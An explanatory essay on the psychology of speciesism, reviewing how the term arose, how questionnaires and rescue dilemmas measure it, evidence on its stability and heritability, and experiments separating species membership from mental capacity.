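# The psychology of speciesism: stable bias or learned cultural attitude?

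## What is speciesism, and what would make it stable or learned?

Speciesism is giving an individual more or less moral weight because of its species. Psychologists often study it with trade-off dilemmas, which ask people whom they would save. In one version, two boats are sinking, nobody aboard can swim, and the participant can rescue only one boat. One carries a single human and the other carries dogs, sometimes as many as 100. Wilks and Caviola found in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021) that most American adults rescue the human even over 100 dogs, while most children between five and nine rescue the dogs.

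The adult answer might come from a fixed part of human psychology, or people might learn it while growing up in societies that eat animals and experiment on them. Deciding between these is hard partly because "speciesism" has more than one definition and "stable" has several meanings, so evidence that settles the question in one sense can be irrelevant in another.

### The word and its two uses

Richard Ryder, a British clinical psychologist who had experimented on animals, coined the word "speciesism" around 1970. Ryder (2005), in *All Beings That Feel Pain Deserve Human Rights*, recalled that it came to him in a bath in Oxford, on the model of "racism" and "sexism". He used it in a pamphlet against animal experiments and then in an essay for the collection *Animals, Men and Morals* (1971). It did not catch on at once, and according to Roger Fjellstrom, who has traced the term's early use,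 the editors of that collection preferred "anthropocentricity". Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher who had known Ryder at Oxford, used the word in a 1973 review of the book for The New York Review of Books and again in *Animal Liberation* (1975), which made it widely known. Singer conceded in the review that the word was ugly, but he liked it because it made the analogy with racism plain.

Ryder and Singer both meant the word "speciesism" as an accusation. Ryder (2001), in *Why I ... believe the tide is turning against speciesism*, defined it as "irrational prejudice against other animals merely because they are of a different species", and Singer likewise described it as prejudice and bias in *Animal Liberation*. Elsewhere, though, Singer called it the "view" that species membership is in itself a reason to give one being's interests more weight than another's. Albersmeier (2021), in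 *Speciesism and Speciescentrism*, points out that this change in wording matters, because a prejudice is a fault by definition, while a view may be right or wrong. Philosophers who favour humans could now use the word for their own position, and many did.

The descriptive claim that people weigh individuals by species is separate from the normative claim that they should not. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) took up only the descriptive claim in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, which introduced a questionnaire for measuring speciesism. Someone can accept the descriptive claim and reject the normative one, as the philosophers Carl Cohen and Bernard Williams did in defending a preference for humans. Someone can also think speciesism would be wrong but doubt that most people are speciesist. Jaquet (2025) calls that doubt "speciesism antirealism" and argues against it in *Ours Is a Speciesist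 World, Really*.

Psychologists do not always keep describing speciesism separate from judging it. In *The Psychology of Speciesism*, a summary for general readers, Caviola calls the research "purely descriptive", then suggests that the link between speciesism and racism might lead people to ask whether speciesism is wrong as well. It might, but surveys cannot show that speciesism is wrong without a moral premise, because the same people can hold both attitudes even if only one of them is a mistake.

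Some philosophers define speciesism as unjustified, including Oscar Horta in *What Is Speciesism?* (2010) and Albersmeier, who proposes "speciescentrism" as the neutral term. Whatever its merits for ethics, this definition would require psychologists to settle a moral dispute before they could identify anyone as speciesist. A questionnaire can measure whom people favour but not whether they are right to, which is a good practical reason for psychologists to use the descriptive sense.

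Scholars also disagree about what the word covers. Singer applied it only to people who treat species itself as the reason for favoring some beings over others. He insisted that believing humans matter more because of their superior capacities was a very different position. Horta and others call both views speciesist, arguing that a racist who appeals to intelligence is still a racist. Psychologists have mostly followed Singer, since they want to know how much species by itself affects people's judgments. Species can also affect how people treat different animals. In the West, people who dote on dogs eat pigs, although the two animals have similar mental abilities.

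### Three reasons for putting humans first

A preference for humans, meaning any tendency to put humans before animals, can have several sources, so two people who would both save a human rather than an animal from a sinking boat may agree on little else.

One person may be speciesist in Singer's sense, meaning she saves the human because it is human and would do so whatever else she learned about the passengers.

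The other may be thinking about minds. Humans reason, speak and plan, abilities that psychologists group as cognitive capacity, and they can keep bargains and answer for what they do. Or he may believe that dogs have less sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain, fear or pleasure. People easily confuse cognitive capacity with sentience, but the two can differ sharply. A newborn baby cannot plan anything, yet hardly anyone doubts that it feels pain. Someone who discounts a dog's pain because he thinks it is fainter than a human's may be wrong about the facts, but he is not a speciesist if he would count equal pains equally. His preference also rests on a belief, which evidence about dogs could change.

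Another reason people favor humans is that most of their family and friends are human. Wilks and Caviola suspect that many children would save a boat carrying their mother over a boat carrying any number of animals. They also suspect that many adults would save a puppy over ten serial killers, so the preference for humans has limits.

Ties can favour animals too. Wilks and Caviola gave each participant a bias score, which sums the person's choices across several boat dilemmas and is above zero when those choices favour humans. In the choices between humans and dogs, children who had regular contact with dogs averaged −2.26, and children without it averaged 2.40. The effect size, written *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical individual lies from the group's average. The difference is 4.66 points and the standard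 deviation about 6.3, so *d* is 0.74, which is fairly large by the usual conventions. Children with regular dog contact also favoured humans over pigs less than the other children did, so the gap may reflect more than fondness for one household pet. But families who keep dogs may have been fonder of animals to begin with. A smaller second study found a gap in the same direction for dogs, but chance could explain it.

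To tell the reasons apart, researchers look for cases where they point to different answers. A chimpanzee may have greater cognitive capacity than a human with a very severe mental disability. Caviola and colleagues argue that most people would not save the chimpanzee, as they would if only cognitive capacity mattered. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) told participants a story in which a magical snowfall had made some monkeys exactly as clever as some people, with an equal capacity for pain. Adults in the United States and Spain still strongly favoured the human.

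The species-based discount is what remains after such an adjustment, the part of an animal's lower moral weight that is due to its species alone. Suppose a person would let one human drown only to save at least 100 monkeys, but the number falls to ten once she learns that the monkeys are as clever and as sentient as the human. Mental capacities then account for one factor of ten, and the species-based discount is at most the other, because the remainder still includes the effect of anything the experimenter did not equalise. *Becoming Speciesist* lists several possible influences, including similarity to humans, lifespan, harmfulness and how disgusting people find the animal. A person who saves the human because monkeys live shorter lives would wrongly appear speciesist in this experiment.

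### What "stable" can mean

Someone who calls speciesism a stable bias may mean that a person's attitude stays the same for weeks or years, that the attitude appears in every culture, that it appears early in childhood without teaching, or that it would survive reflection. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Persistence within a person is the easiest to check. Researchers give the same people the same questionnaire twice and compute a correlation, written *r*, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 0 meaning that they do not. When Caviola and colleagues gave people their Speciesism Scale twice, four weeks apart, the two sets of scores were closely correlated. This result is narrower than the word "stable" suggests, because a correlation reflects how people score relative to one another. If every participant became less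 speciesist by one point, *r* would be 1. Four weeks is also short compared with the years it takes a child to become an adult.

These studies provide only indirect evidence about longer periods. In the first boat study by Wilks and Caviola, older adults favoured humans over dogs slightly more than younger adults did (*r* = .17). People may come to favour humans more as they age, or later generations may have grown up with kinder ideas about animals. A survey at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

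Whether speciesism appears in every culture depends on how specifically it is described. Caviola and colleagues say that it is evident across cultures but varies in its local form: some people in China eat dogs, many Hindus revere cows, and Europeans ate horses far more readily in the past than they do now. Ranking humans above other animals may therefore be close to universal, while ranking dogs above pigs is plainly local. Even a universal attitude could still be learned, because societies everywhere have used animals for food, clothing and labour, and so have had reason to teach it.

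Favouritism towards one's own group tends to emerge by the preschool years, so if favouring humans were the same sort of thing, it should emerge about as early. Wilks and Caviola found instead that five- to nine-year-olds had only a weak preference for humans over pigs and, in their first study, no reliable preference for humans over dogs. They concluded that the strong adult form is probably a socially acquired ideology, which people may absorb in adolescence. This is a reasonable guess, but age of onset is an imperfect guide to origin. Some traits appear late without being learned, as wisdom teeth do, and an attitude present at five may still be learned, because a five-year-old has already had years of picture books and family dinners.

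Survival under reflection is the hardest to observe. Philosophers sometimes describe it in terms of extrapolated values, the values people would hold if they knew more, reasoned better and reflected longer. A thought experiment by the philosopher Travis Timmerman, which Jaquet sets out and criticises, illustrates what such reflection might involve. A baby called Anomaly is born to human parents with a mutation so large that, by her genes, she belongs to a new species. She looks like any other baby, and her mind will develop about as far as a dog's. Irene is a woman with a cognitive disability whose mind is at about the same level. A malicious doctor gives her a drug that makes her look exactly like a dog but leaves her DNA human. If species depends on genes, speciesism gives Anomaly a lower status than other babies, and if it depends on outward traits, Irene loses her status when she takes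 the drug. Most people would find both results absurd. Timmerman concludes that self-described speciesists would drop their principle if they saw this, and so that they never really believed it.

Jaquet doubts that they would drop the principle. They would more likely insist that Anomaly and Irene are both human, and blame the biologists' definitions. Even if some did give the principle up, Jaquet argues, they would be changing their minds, and nobody can abandon a belief without having held it first. That seems right, and it matters for what "stable" means, because a sincere attitude can last for decades and still give way the first time someone thinks it through.

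An attitude can therefore be both learned and stable. People learn their first language entirely from others and usually keep it for life. Wilks and Caviola describe the adult attitude as socially acquired "and, thus, potentially malleable", but that inference is too quick, because what people learn in adolescence from everyone around them can be very hard to change.

An evolved tendency can be flexible. People inherit the ability to tan, for example, but how dark their skin gets depends on the sun. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured both partiality towards one's own species, which helps bind groups together, and attention to signs of intelligence, which helps in spotting allies and threats. Both tendencies favour a human over a sheep, but they conflict when a monkey is more intelligent than the human it is compared with. If people inherited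 both, what a society teaches children about animal minds could change their judgments considerably without changing either tendency.

Wilks and Caviola propose comparing children from communities that treat animals differently, which would test learning better than age alone. Their participants were mostly white, English-speaking and urban, and such children meet animals mainly as pets and cartoon characters. If the strong preference for humans is learned from how adults treat animals, it should appear earlier where young children regularly see adults slaughter animals or put them to work. If it appeared at the same age everywhere, maturation would be the better explanation.

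## How do psychologists measure speciesism, and how much does a person's score change?

Psychologists measure speciesism with boat dilemmas and questionnaires so that they can compare communities or follow one person through life. The most common questionnaire is the Speciesism Scale, in which people rate six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A person's score is the average of the six ratings.

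### From 27 statements to six

Caviola and colleagues drafted statements about animals, adapting some from older questionnaires, and asked outside experts, including Singer and Horta, to critique them. They kept 27 and gave them to 1,108 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They then ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. If the people who approve of circuses are mostly the people who approve of hunting for sport, a single underlying attitude, called a factor, may explain both answers.

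The statements fell into two groups. The larger group had 22 statements, which covered general claims about the worth of animals and practices such as circuses, cosmetics testing and leather. The other five were about food, for example that it is wrong to eat fish, and Caviola and colleagues called the attitude behind them ethical vegetarianism. People who scored high on speciesism tended to score low on ethical vegetarianism, but the correlation was only moderate (*r* = −.35). Approval of hunting for sport went with the speciesism statements, while approval of hunting for food went with the vegetarian ones.

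Caviola and colleagues explain the split by the meat paradox, in which most people do not want animals to suffer but eat them anyway. Someone may reject speciesism when doing so requires no sacrifice, yet hold a separate set of beliefs about eating meat. People also have reasons for eating meat that do not involve ranking species, such as thinking they need it to stay healthy. The researchers left out the food statements to measure speciesism alone. As a result, the scale does not cover the most common way people use animals, and someone who eats meat every day can still score low on it.

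They chose ten statements from the larger group and tested whether a single factor could account for the answers. It could not, because several pairs of statements overlapped. For instance, circuses and hunting for sport are both entertainment. They dropped one statement from each of four pairs, and the remaining six fitted a single factor well, both in the original sample and in a new one of 187 people. One dropped statement was that some beings matter more than others "just because they belong to a certain species", which is almost the definition of speciesism. It overlapped with "Morally, animals always count for less than humans", which stayed. The other five statements on the final scale say that humans may use animals however they want, that circuses may keep animals, that people may trade animals like possessions, that researchers may perform medical experiments on animals that they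 would not perform on any human, and that chimpanzees should have basic legal rights. Disagreement with the last one counts as speciesist.

Answers to the six statements were consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, was .81, and researchers usually regard anything above .8 as good. The average score was 3.64, with a standard deviation of 1.25. Since 4 means "neither agree nor disagree", the average American in the sample leaned slightly towards rejecting the statements. This is compatible with the boat experiments, in which most American adults would save one human over 100 dogs, because a person can deny that humans may use animals "however they want to" and still save the human every time. So the scale is good for ranking people against one another, but a score below 4 does not mean that someone is free of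 speciesism.

### What the scores predict

Caviola and colleagues then tested whether the scores were related to behavior. They asked 140 Americans to each divide 100 points between two charities, and made a real donation of $100 in proportion to the answers. Both charities were described as sparing one individual a day of pain and suffering for $10, and the descriptions differed only in whom the charity helped. On average, participants gave 68 points to humans over animals, 72 to humans with severe mental disabilities over chimpanzees, and 69 to dogs over pigs.

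People who scored high on the scale favoured the better-funded side more strongly in all three cases. Their lower opinion of animals' minds could have explained this, as could lower empathy, so the researchers controlled for both, along with age, gender and several other attitudes. The scores still explained a further 17 percent of the variation in how people divided money between humans and animals, and a further 7 percent in each of the other two cases. The chimpanzee case is the most informative because participants on average gave more money to the disabled humans, even though they rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent (67 against 54 on a 100-point scale). The dog and pig case is also informative because no statement on the scale compares one kind of animal with another.

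The second test involved time. Ninety-nine students at a British university filled in the scale and then chose one of two sealed envelopes, each holding a charity's publicity material for them to comment on. One charity helped homeless people, and the other campaigned for legal rights for chimpanzees. The 66 students who chose the homeless charity had an average score of 3.31, against 2.73 for the 33 who chose the chimpanzee charity. The result is partly circular, because one of the six statements on the scale is that chimpanzees should have legal rights. Caviola and colleagues also acknowledge that some students may have guessed the purpose of the study and tried to be consistent.

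At the end, the students could take a snack. The 26 who took beef jerky or pork crackling had scored higher on average (3.47) than the 72 who took peanuts or rice crackers (2.98). After the researchers controlled for the other measures, the relationship fell just short of statistical significance. The scale has no statements about food, so a weak link with food choice is about what one would expect.

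### Does approving of circuses make someone speciesist?

Psychologists were measuring attitudes to animals long before 2018, using questionnaires such as the Animal Attitude Scale (Herzog, Betchart and Pittman, 1991) and the Animal Rights Scale (Wuensch, Jenkins and Poteat, 2002). Caviola and colleagues objected that some of the statements in these questionnaires are about facts, such as the claim that there are "plenty of viable alternatives" to using animals in research. Someone who thinks animal research is wrong can still believe there are no alternatives. People who count humans and animals equally may also respond differently to other statements because they disagree about ethics. A person who judges acts only by their results might accept a harmful experiment that would save many lives, whether the subjects were animals or humans, while a person who thinks some acts are always forbidden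 would refuse.

A similar objection applies to the Speciesism Scale. Piazza (2026), in *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism*, argues that five of its six statements measure approval of using animals, and that only the one about animals always counting for less comes close to Singer's idea that equal interests deserve equal weight. For example, a woman who believes that elephants enjoy performing may approve of circuses, while a man who finds circuses cruel may still think that a human's pain matters a hundred times more than an elephant's. She would score as more speciesist on the circus statement, although he gives more weight to species. Piazza worries that researchers cannot find out how far speciesism causes people to accept the exploitation of animals if their measure of speciesism already includes that acceptance.

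Caviola and colleagues considered this problem when they built the scale. They argued that abstract principles are easy to agree with. Someone may accept that species is morally irrelevant and yet see nothing wrong with hunting for sport, and a concrete statement exposes the inconsistency. Concrete statements are also easier for non-philosophers. They conceded that beliefs about how much circus animals suffer would affect the answers, and said they had aimed for a balance between abstract and concrete statements.

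This defends the hunting statement well, because nobody thinks the deer is unharmed. It is less convincing for the circus statement, which is the one they kept from that overlapping pair. But Piazza's count is a little harsh. The statement about medical experiments concerns those that "we would not perform on any human", and "any human" includes newborn babies and people with severe mental disabilities. Anyone who agrees after considering this is drawing a line at the species, or at something that goes with it, such as family ties, but most people answering a survey probably don't think it through.

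Evidence from Spain strengthens the objection. Suárez Yera (2020), in *Conceptualización y Medida del Especismo en el Contexto Español*, gave 215 people Spanish versions of the Speciesism Scale and the Animal Attitude Scale and found high correlations between them. She took this as a sign that the translations worked. Piazza cites a later article from the same project as a sign that both questionnaires measure general support for using animals. Both interpretations can be right. If they are, a high score on the Speciesism Scale may reflect speciesism or any other reason people have for using animals.

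Translation can also change what a statement means. The German version, from Caviola, Everett and Faber's *Speciesism Scale German*, turns the statement about trading animals like possessions into a broader one about treating them like property. In three Turkish samples, answers to the chimpanzee statement hardly correlated with answers to the other five, so the researchers dropped it. Differences in average scores between countries may therefore be partly due to wording.

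Piazza prefers statements that express the principle directly, such as "human interests should always be given priority" when they conflict with those of animals. *Classic Psychedelics and Human–Animal Relations* used five such statements, and the answers were about as consistent (alpha .87) as those on the Speciesism Scale. Piazza also recommends the Human Supremacy Beliefs Scale, by the psychologists Kristof Dhont and Gordon Hodson, which includes the statement that an animal's life "is just not of equal value" to a human's. But Singer could agree with that statement without being speciesist in his own sense, because he holds that a being with a richer mental life may lose more by dying.

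Another questionnaire, the Ambivalent Speciesism Scale, treats speciesism as several attitudes. Altınal and Tekdemir developed it in Turkish, and its 15 statements cover belief in human superiority, the use of animal names as insults, and "protective" speciesism. Protective speciesism includes supporting small farms that treat animals better, instead of the meat industry. *Meat-eating justifications in Türkiye* reports a correlation of .57 between scores on this scale and those on another established speciesism scale. Two good measures of a single attitude would normally agree more closely.

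Schenk, Agranov and colleagues (2026), in a comment also called *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism*, warn that psychologists may be treating different things as one because they share a name. They also argue that trade-off dilemmas make any choice "speciesist" by default, because participants must save one side or the other and so favour some species. This goes too far, since a person who always saves the boat with more passengers favours no species, and researchers could detect this with a series of dilemmas that vary the numbers. Their point that someone might save a pig because it is worth money or meat is harder to answer.

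In the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston, Bain, Hornsey and Bastian published in 2016, people place each of 30 beings and things, from relatives and foreigners to chickens and trees, in one of four zones, running from an inner circle of moral concern to outside the moral boundary. The scale avoids forced choices, so people can put a chimpanzee and a stranger in the same zone. But the total score rises with concern for anything on the list, including murderers and coral reefs, so a researcher studying speciesism has to ignore the total and compare where people place particular humans and particular animals.

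### Four weeks and sixteen months

Caviola and colleagues gave the Speciesism Scale to 677 Americans and, without having warned them, invited them all to take it again four weeks later. Among the 333 who did, the two sets of scores correlated at .88.

That correlation is about as high as it could be. People's answers always contain some noise, such as ticking 5 one day and 6 the next, which lowers the correlation even if nobody's views have changed. A common estimate of the maximum is the square root of the product of the two alphas, √(.89 × .90), or about .89. Some participants may have remembered their earlier answers, which would raise the correlation, although the researchers had mixed in other questions as a distraction.

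The correlation also gives a rough idea of how much one person's score changes. If the scores had the same standard deviation as in the first sample, 1.25, and the average did not shift, the standard deviation of the change would be 1.25 × √(2 × (1 − .88)), or about 0.6. Roughly two people in three would then score within 0.6 points of their first score. A change of 0.6 points is like moving three or four of the six answers by one step in the same direction. The paper does not report whether the average shifted.

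So a person's score reflects more than a passing mood. Caviola and colleagues also conclude that speciesism is a stable view, as racism and sexism are. Four weeks is long enough to show that it is an attitude of some kind, but not that the attitude is hard to change, because little will have happened to most participants in that time to change it. In *Time Matters*, de Lint, Schiller and colleagues (2026) point out that shifting a belief such as speciesism may take months of repeated exposure to new ideas, and that change may depend more on events, such as leaving home, than on how much time has passed. Change may also come suddenly. If one adult in 20 completely rethought their view of animals every year, society would be transformed over a decade, but a four-week study of 333 people would include only about one person who changed in this way.

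Longer studies are scarce. In *Longitudinal Effects of Human Supremacy Beliefs and Vegetarianism Threat on Moral Exclusion*, Leite, Dhont and Hodson surveyed 402 Americans, and 219 of them again 16 months later. They used the Human Supremacy Beliefs Scale, not the Speciesism Scale, and scores from the two surveys correlated at .86. The people who dropped out had started with similar views to those who stayed, so selective dropout probably does not explain the result. Given Piazza's doubts, this is arguably better evidence than the four-week study, because more of its statements are about rank.

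The same participants also ticked which of 20 listed animals they felt morally obliged to show concern for. In the first survey, 90 percent ticked dogs, 51 percent pigs and 29 percent snails. The share of food animals a person ticked correlated only .52 with the share they ticked 16 months later. People seem to have kept their general belief about the rank of humans while changing their minds about pigs and cows. The method may explain part of this instability, because participants could only tick an animal or leave it blank, and someone with mild concern for pigs could easily do either.

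Leite and colleagues also found that people with stronger beliefs in human supremacy ticked fewer animals 16 months later than their first list would have predicted, while the first list did not predict later beliefs about supremacy. They conclude that the general belief comes first, which is plausible, but they acknowledge that two surveys cannot fully separate lasting differences between people from changes within a person. Their participants were adults, with an average age of 43 at the second survey, so if people acquire the attitude in adolescence, as Wilks and Caviola suspect, these participants had acquired it decades earlier.

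### Why heritable differences would not make the average innate

Some of the lasting differences between people may come from their genes. Researchers estimate how much by comparing identical twins, who share virtually all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait, genes probably influence it. The trait's heritability is the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences. A rough estimate is twice the gap between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If those correlations are .8 and .4, the estimated heritability is 2 × (.8 − .4), or 80 percent.

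The most relevant twin evidence concerns eating meat. Dutch researchers analysed answers from 8,196 people in the Netherlands Twin Register. Food Matters Live reported that they estimated the heritability of vegetarianism at 77 percent and of not eating meat at 80 percent, and attributed the rest to experiences that twins do not share. But the reasons people could give for not eating meat included allergy, illness, weight and dislike as well as beliefs, according to Pork Business' *Could the Choice to Eat Meat Be in Our DNA?* An inherited distaste for meat would therefore count towards the 80 percent, whatever a person thought about animals.

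Opinions can also be heritable. James Olson of the University of Western Ontario asked 336 pairs of twins 30 questions, on subjects from the death penalty to reading books. Scientific American's *Genes May Hold Sway over Opinions* reported a possible genetic link for 26 of the questions. People presumably inherit temperaments that make some views more appealing, rather than the views themselves. Speciesism might be heritable in the same way, perhaps through empathy, since people with more empathic concern score lower on the Speciesism Scale (*r* = −.46).

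If twin researchers found speciesism scores to be 80 percent heritable, the average attitude could still be learned, because heritability describes why people within a population differ, not why the population has the average it has. According to surveys by the Vegetarian Resource Group, the share of Americans who are vegetarian or vegan rose from 1 percent in 1994 to 6 percent in 2022, which is too quick for genes to be responsible, however heritable vegetarianism may be. A trait can also have low heritability and still be genetic. People have two hands because of their genes, but the heritability of the number of hands is low because the differences between people come largely from accidents. Similarly, if evolution had given everyone an identical bias towards humans, twin studies would find no heritability in it.

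The Dutch estimates attributed none of the variation to the upbringing that twins share, but this does not rule out learning. If parents differed in what they taught their children about eating animals, fraternal twins would resemble each other more than their genes predict. But a belief that nearly everyone in a country learns does not create differences between pairs of twins, so a twin study within that country cannot detect it.

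## Do adults favour humans because of species or because of mental abilities?

Twin studies and questionnaires compare people with one another, so they cannot explain why nearly everyone puts humans first. In the Moral Machine, a worldwide online survey about whom self-driving cars should spare, saving humans over animals was among the strongest preferences. Either species or mental ability could explain this. In ordinary life the two are confounded, meaning they occur together and their effects are hard to separate, because nearly every human reasons, speaks and plans far better than any animal. To separate them, researchers have to invent cases, such as a chimpanzee that is as clever as the human beside it, or cleverer.

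The early dilemma studies did not separate the effect of species from that of mental abilities. *An Empirical Study of Moral Intuitions* (Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen, 1993) found that people generally chose humans over animals and relatives over strangers. *Choosing Between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal* (Topolski, Weaver and colleagues, 2013) found that a significant number of people would put their own pet before a foreign tourist, so affection can outweigh species. But a pet and a tourist differ in species, intelligence and familiarity, so this choice cannot show how much each factor counts.

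### Chimpanzees as clever as people

Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, varied species and cognitive capacity separately in six studies of 2,217 Americans recruited online. In one, 250 people read about scientists watching chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans solve puzzles. Some chimpanzees and some humans had "lower" capacity, meaning they could barely communicate, were not self-aware and could not plan. Others had "higher" capacity, with some language, a basic sense of right and wrong, and feelings such as grief and guilt. The researchers stressed that a chimpanzee and a human at the same level had exactly the same mental capacities, and that all of them could suffer equally. They add that they do not believe this of real impaired people, and stipulated it only to isolate the effect of species.

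Participants then imagined pairs of individuals who both had a lethal disease, with medicine for only one of them. They answered on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant that saving either was equally right. Another 253 people faced similar choices after reading that technology might one day give some chimpanzees human or even superhuman intelligence.

| Study | Who is cleverer | Save the human | Either is equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
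|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired humans | Human | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Impaired humans | Neither (both higher) | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Impaired humans | Neither (both lower) | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Impaired humans | Chimpanzee | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Enhanced chimpanzees | Human | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Enhanced chimpanzees | Neither | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Enhanced chimpanzees | Chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

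If only mental capacity mattered, people would have been indifferent between a human and a chimpanzee of equal capacity, and would have saved the chimpanzee when it was cleverer. Most people were not indifferent between equals, and 53.3 percent chose the human over a cleverer, enhanced chimpanzee. However, that majority is small enough that chance could have produced it from an even split.

The average answers give a rough estimate of how much each factor counted. The estimate assumes that an answer's distance from 4, in the human's favour, is the sum of a fixed bonus for being human, S, and a bonus for being the cleverer one, C. In the study of impaired humans, the distance was 2.28 when the human was cleverer, so S + C = 2.28, and 1.35 when the chimpanzee was, so S − C = 1.35. That makes S about 1.8 and C about 0.5. The same calculation for the enhanced chimpanzees gives about 1.4 and 0.6.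 Being human therefore counted about four times as much as being cleverer in the study of impaired humans, but only about twice as much in the study of enhanced chimpanzees, where the gaps in intelligence were wider. How far species outweighs intelligence depends on the size of the difference in intelligence that the experimenter describes.

People also gave intelligence less weight when choosing between two humans than when choosing between two chimpanzees. In the study of impaired humans, 32 percent of participants would save the more intelligent human, and nearly all the rest thought either choice equally right. With chimpanzees, 48 percent would save the more intelligent one. Caviola and colleagues suggest that this difference may itself be speciesist. Someone can sincerely believe that humans matter more because they are intelligent, yet care much less about intelligence when comparing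 one human with another.

### Does the typical member of a species matter?

Several philosophers, including Cohen and T. M. Scanlon, have a different explanation for why severely impaired humans have full moral status. On their view, an individual's status depends on what members of its species are typically like, so severely impaired humans have the same status as other humans because humans can typically reason.

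To test whether ordinary people think this way, Caviola and colleagues invented an extraterrestrial species, the Atlans. Some of their 559 participants read that Atlans were typically as clever as humans, others read that Atlans typically had basic minds, and a third group read about monkeys. Each species also had a few untypical members, so a dull Atlan could come from a clever species or a dull one. On average, 55 percent of participants put humans before Atlans when Atlans were typically clever, and 60 percent when they were typically dull. Chance could easily explain that difference. It is in the direction the philosophers' principle predicts, so a weak effect is possible, but most people who favour impaired humans seem to have some other reason.

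Participants put humans before monkeys much more often (85 percent) than they put humans before Atlans. Since Atlans and monkeys are equally non-human, favouring one's own species cannot explain this gap. A follow-up with 249 people found the gap again, although participants rated typical Atlans and monkeys similarly for mental capacity and similarity to humans. They did, however, think of monkeys as animals more than they did Atlans (6.5 versus 4.3 out of 7). Caviola and colleagues suggest that there may be a bias against animals as such, perhaps because people are used to treating animals as inferior and have no habits about extraterrestrials. If so, part of the preference for humans would be learned. They call the finding exploratory and point out that a clever monkey may be harder to imagine than a clever alien.

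### Loyalty to one's own species, or a ranking of species

People who favour humans purely because of species may do so in either of two ways. Species-relativism is the view that all individuals should put their own species first, so a chimpanzee should favour chimpanzees. Species-absolutism is the view that humans matter more in themselves, so even a chimpanzee should favour humans. Caviola and colleagues compare relativism to the attitude of an American who says "America first" and accepts that a French person may say "France first", and absolutism to the belief that Americans are superior to everyone else.

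Researchers can separate these views by varying the rescuer's species. In one study, 394 people read that an accident had trapped chimpanzees and impaired humans of similar ability in a research facility, and that one individual could bring food to only one group. When the rescuer was human, 79 percent said it should feed the humans. When the rescuer was a chimpanzee, 60 percent said it should feed the chimpanzees. Pure absolutism cannot explain why most people favoured the chimpanzees in the second case, and pure relativism cannot explain why that majority was smaller than the first.

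Another 214 people judged rescues in which the rescuer was a human or an Atlan and every individual was as intelligent as a normal human. Fifty-six percent thought a human should save a human over an Atlan, while 40 percent thought an Atlan should save an Atlan over a human. In the most telling case, an Atlan chose between a human and a Bredlan, a member of a third species. Neither belonged to the Atlan's own species, so loyalty was irrelevant and any preference for the human must come from thinking that humans matter more. Eighteen percent wanted the Atlan to save the human, 10 percent wanted it to save the Bredlan, and 72 percent wanted it to flip a coin. Religious participants were no more absolutist than others, although the researchers had expected them to be.

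So when minds are equal and advanced, only a minority of adults ranks humans higher in an absolute sense, and much of the remaining preference for humans looks like loyalty. An adult who saves a human rather than dogs from a sinking boat need not think the dogs are worth less, just as parents who save their own child first need not think other children are worth less. But loyalty is a better reason for helping one's own than for harming others. Few people think that loving their children entitles them to injure someone else's, yet most accept that scientists may injure animals to help human patients.

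### Harming a few to save many

Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) studied harm directly in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, which reports ten studies with 4,662 participants. The title comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Under utilitarianism, people should do whatever produces the most good overall. Kant's ethics includes rules, called deontological constraints, against harming innocent people even for a good end. Nozick's slogan would mean that these rules protect only humans and that people may trade animals' lives off against one another, an idea he discussed without fully endorsing.

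In the main dilemma, a virus will kill 100 individuals unless researchers infect and kill ten healthy ones to find a vaccine. The ten and the 100 always belong to the same species, so if people merely thought a pig's life worth a hundredth of a human's, the lower value would apply equally to both groups and cancel out. Any difference between species in people's answers must come from how strongly they think a rule protects the victims.

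On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), 905 Americans rated killing ten to save others at 2.85 on average for humans, 4.35 for dogs and for chimpanzees, and 4.85 for pigs. Sixty-five percent said that killing ten humans was never right, however many it saved, and 25 percent said the same of pigs. People therefore have weaker rules against killing animals than against killing humans, but they do have them, which counts against Nozick's slogan as a description of ordinary morality. These rules also don't follow intelligence closely. Pigs got less protection than dogs, which are about as intelligent, and no more than squirrels, which are less intelligent.

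When the victims and the beneficiaries belonged to different species, 86 percent of 142 participants thought it right to kill ten pigs to save 100 humans, and 4 percent thought it right to kill ten humans to save 100 pigs. Behaviour differed too. The researchers told 200 people on the University of Oxford campus about a planned (in fact fictitious) medical experiment on 50 subjects that would help thousands of others of the same kind. When the subjects were infants, 38 percent spent time writing arguments for a campaign against the experiment, compared with 19 percent when they were pigs.

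To test whether mental capacity explained the preference for humans, Caviola and colleagues gave 233 people the vaccine dilemma with either intelligent chimpanzees or severely impaired humans. Participants rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent, yet thought killing them more acceptable (4.43 against 3.47). This gap of about one point is roughly two thirds of the 1.5-point gap between ordinary humans and chimpanzees in the main study. Mental capacity had some effect of its own, since people rated killing intelligent Atlans about half a point less acceptable than killing less intelligent ones.

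The most extreme comparison was between patients in a persistent vegetative state and puppies. In the story, the patients had permanently lost the ability to feel anything, while the puppies had an extremely high capacity for happiness and pain. The 201 participants were more averse to harming the puppies but still thought killing them was more acceptable than killing the patients (3.80 versus 3.10), which neither cognitive capacity nor sentience can explain.

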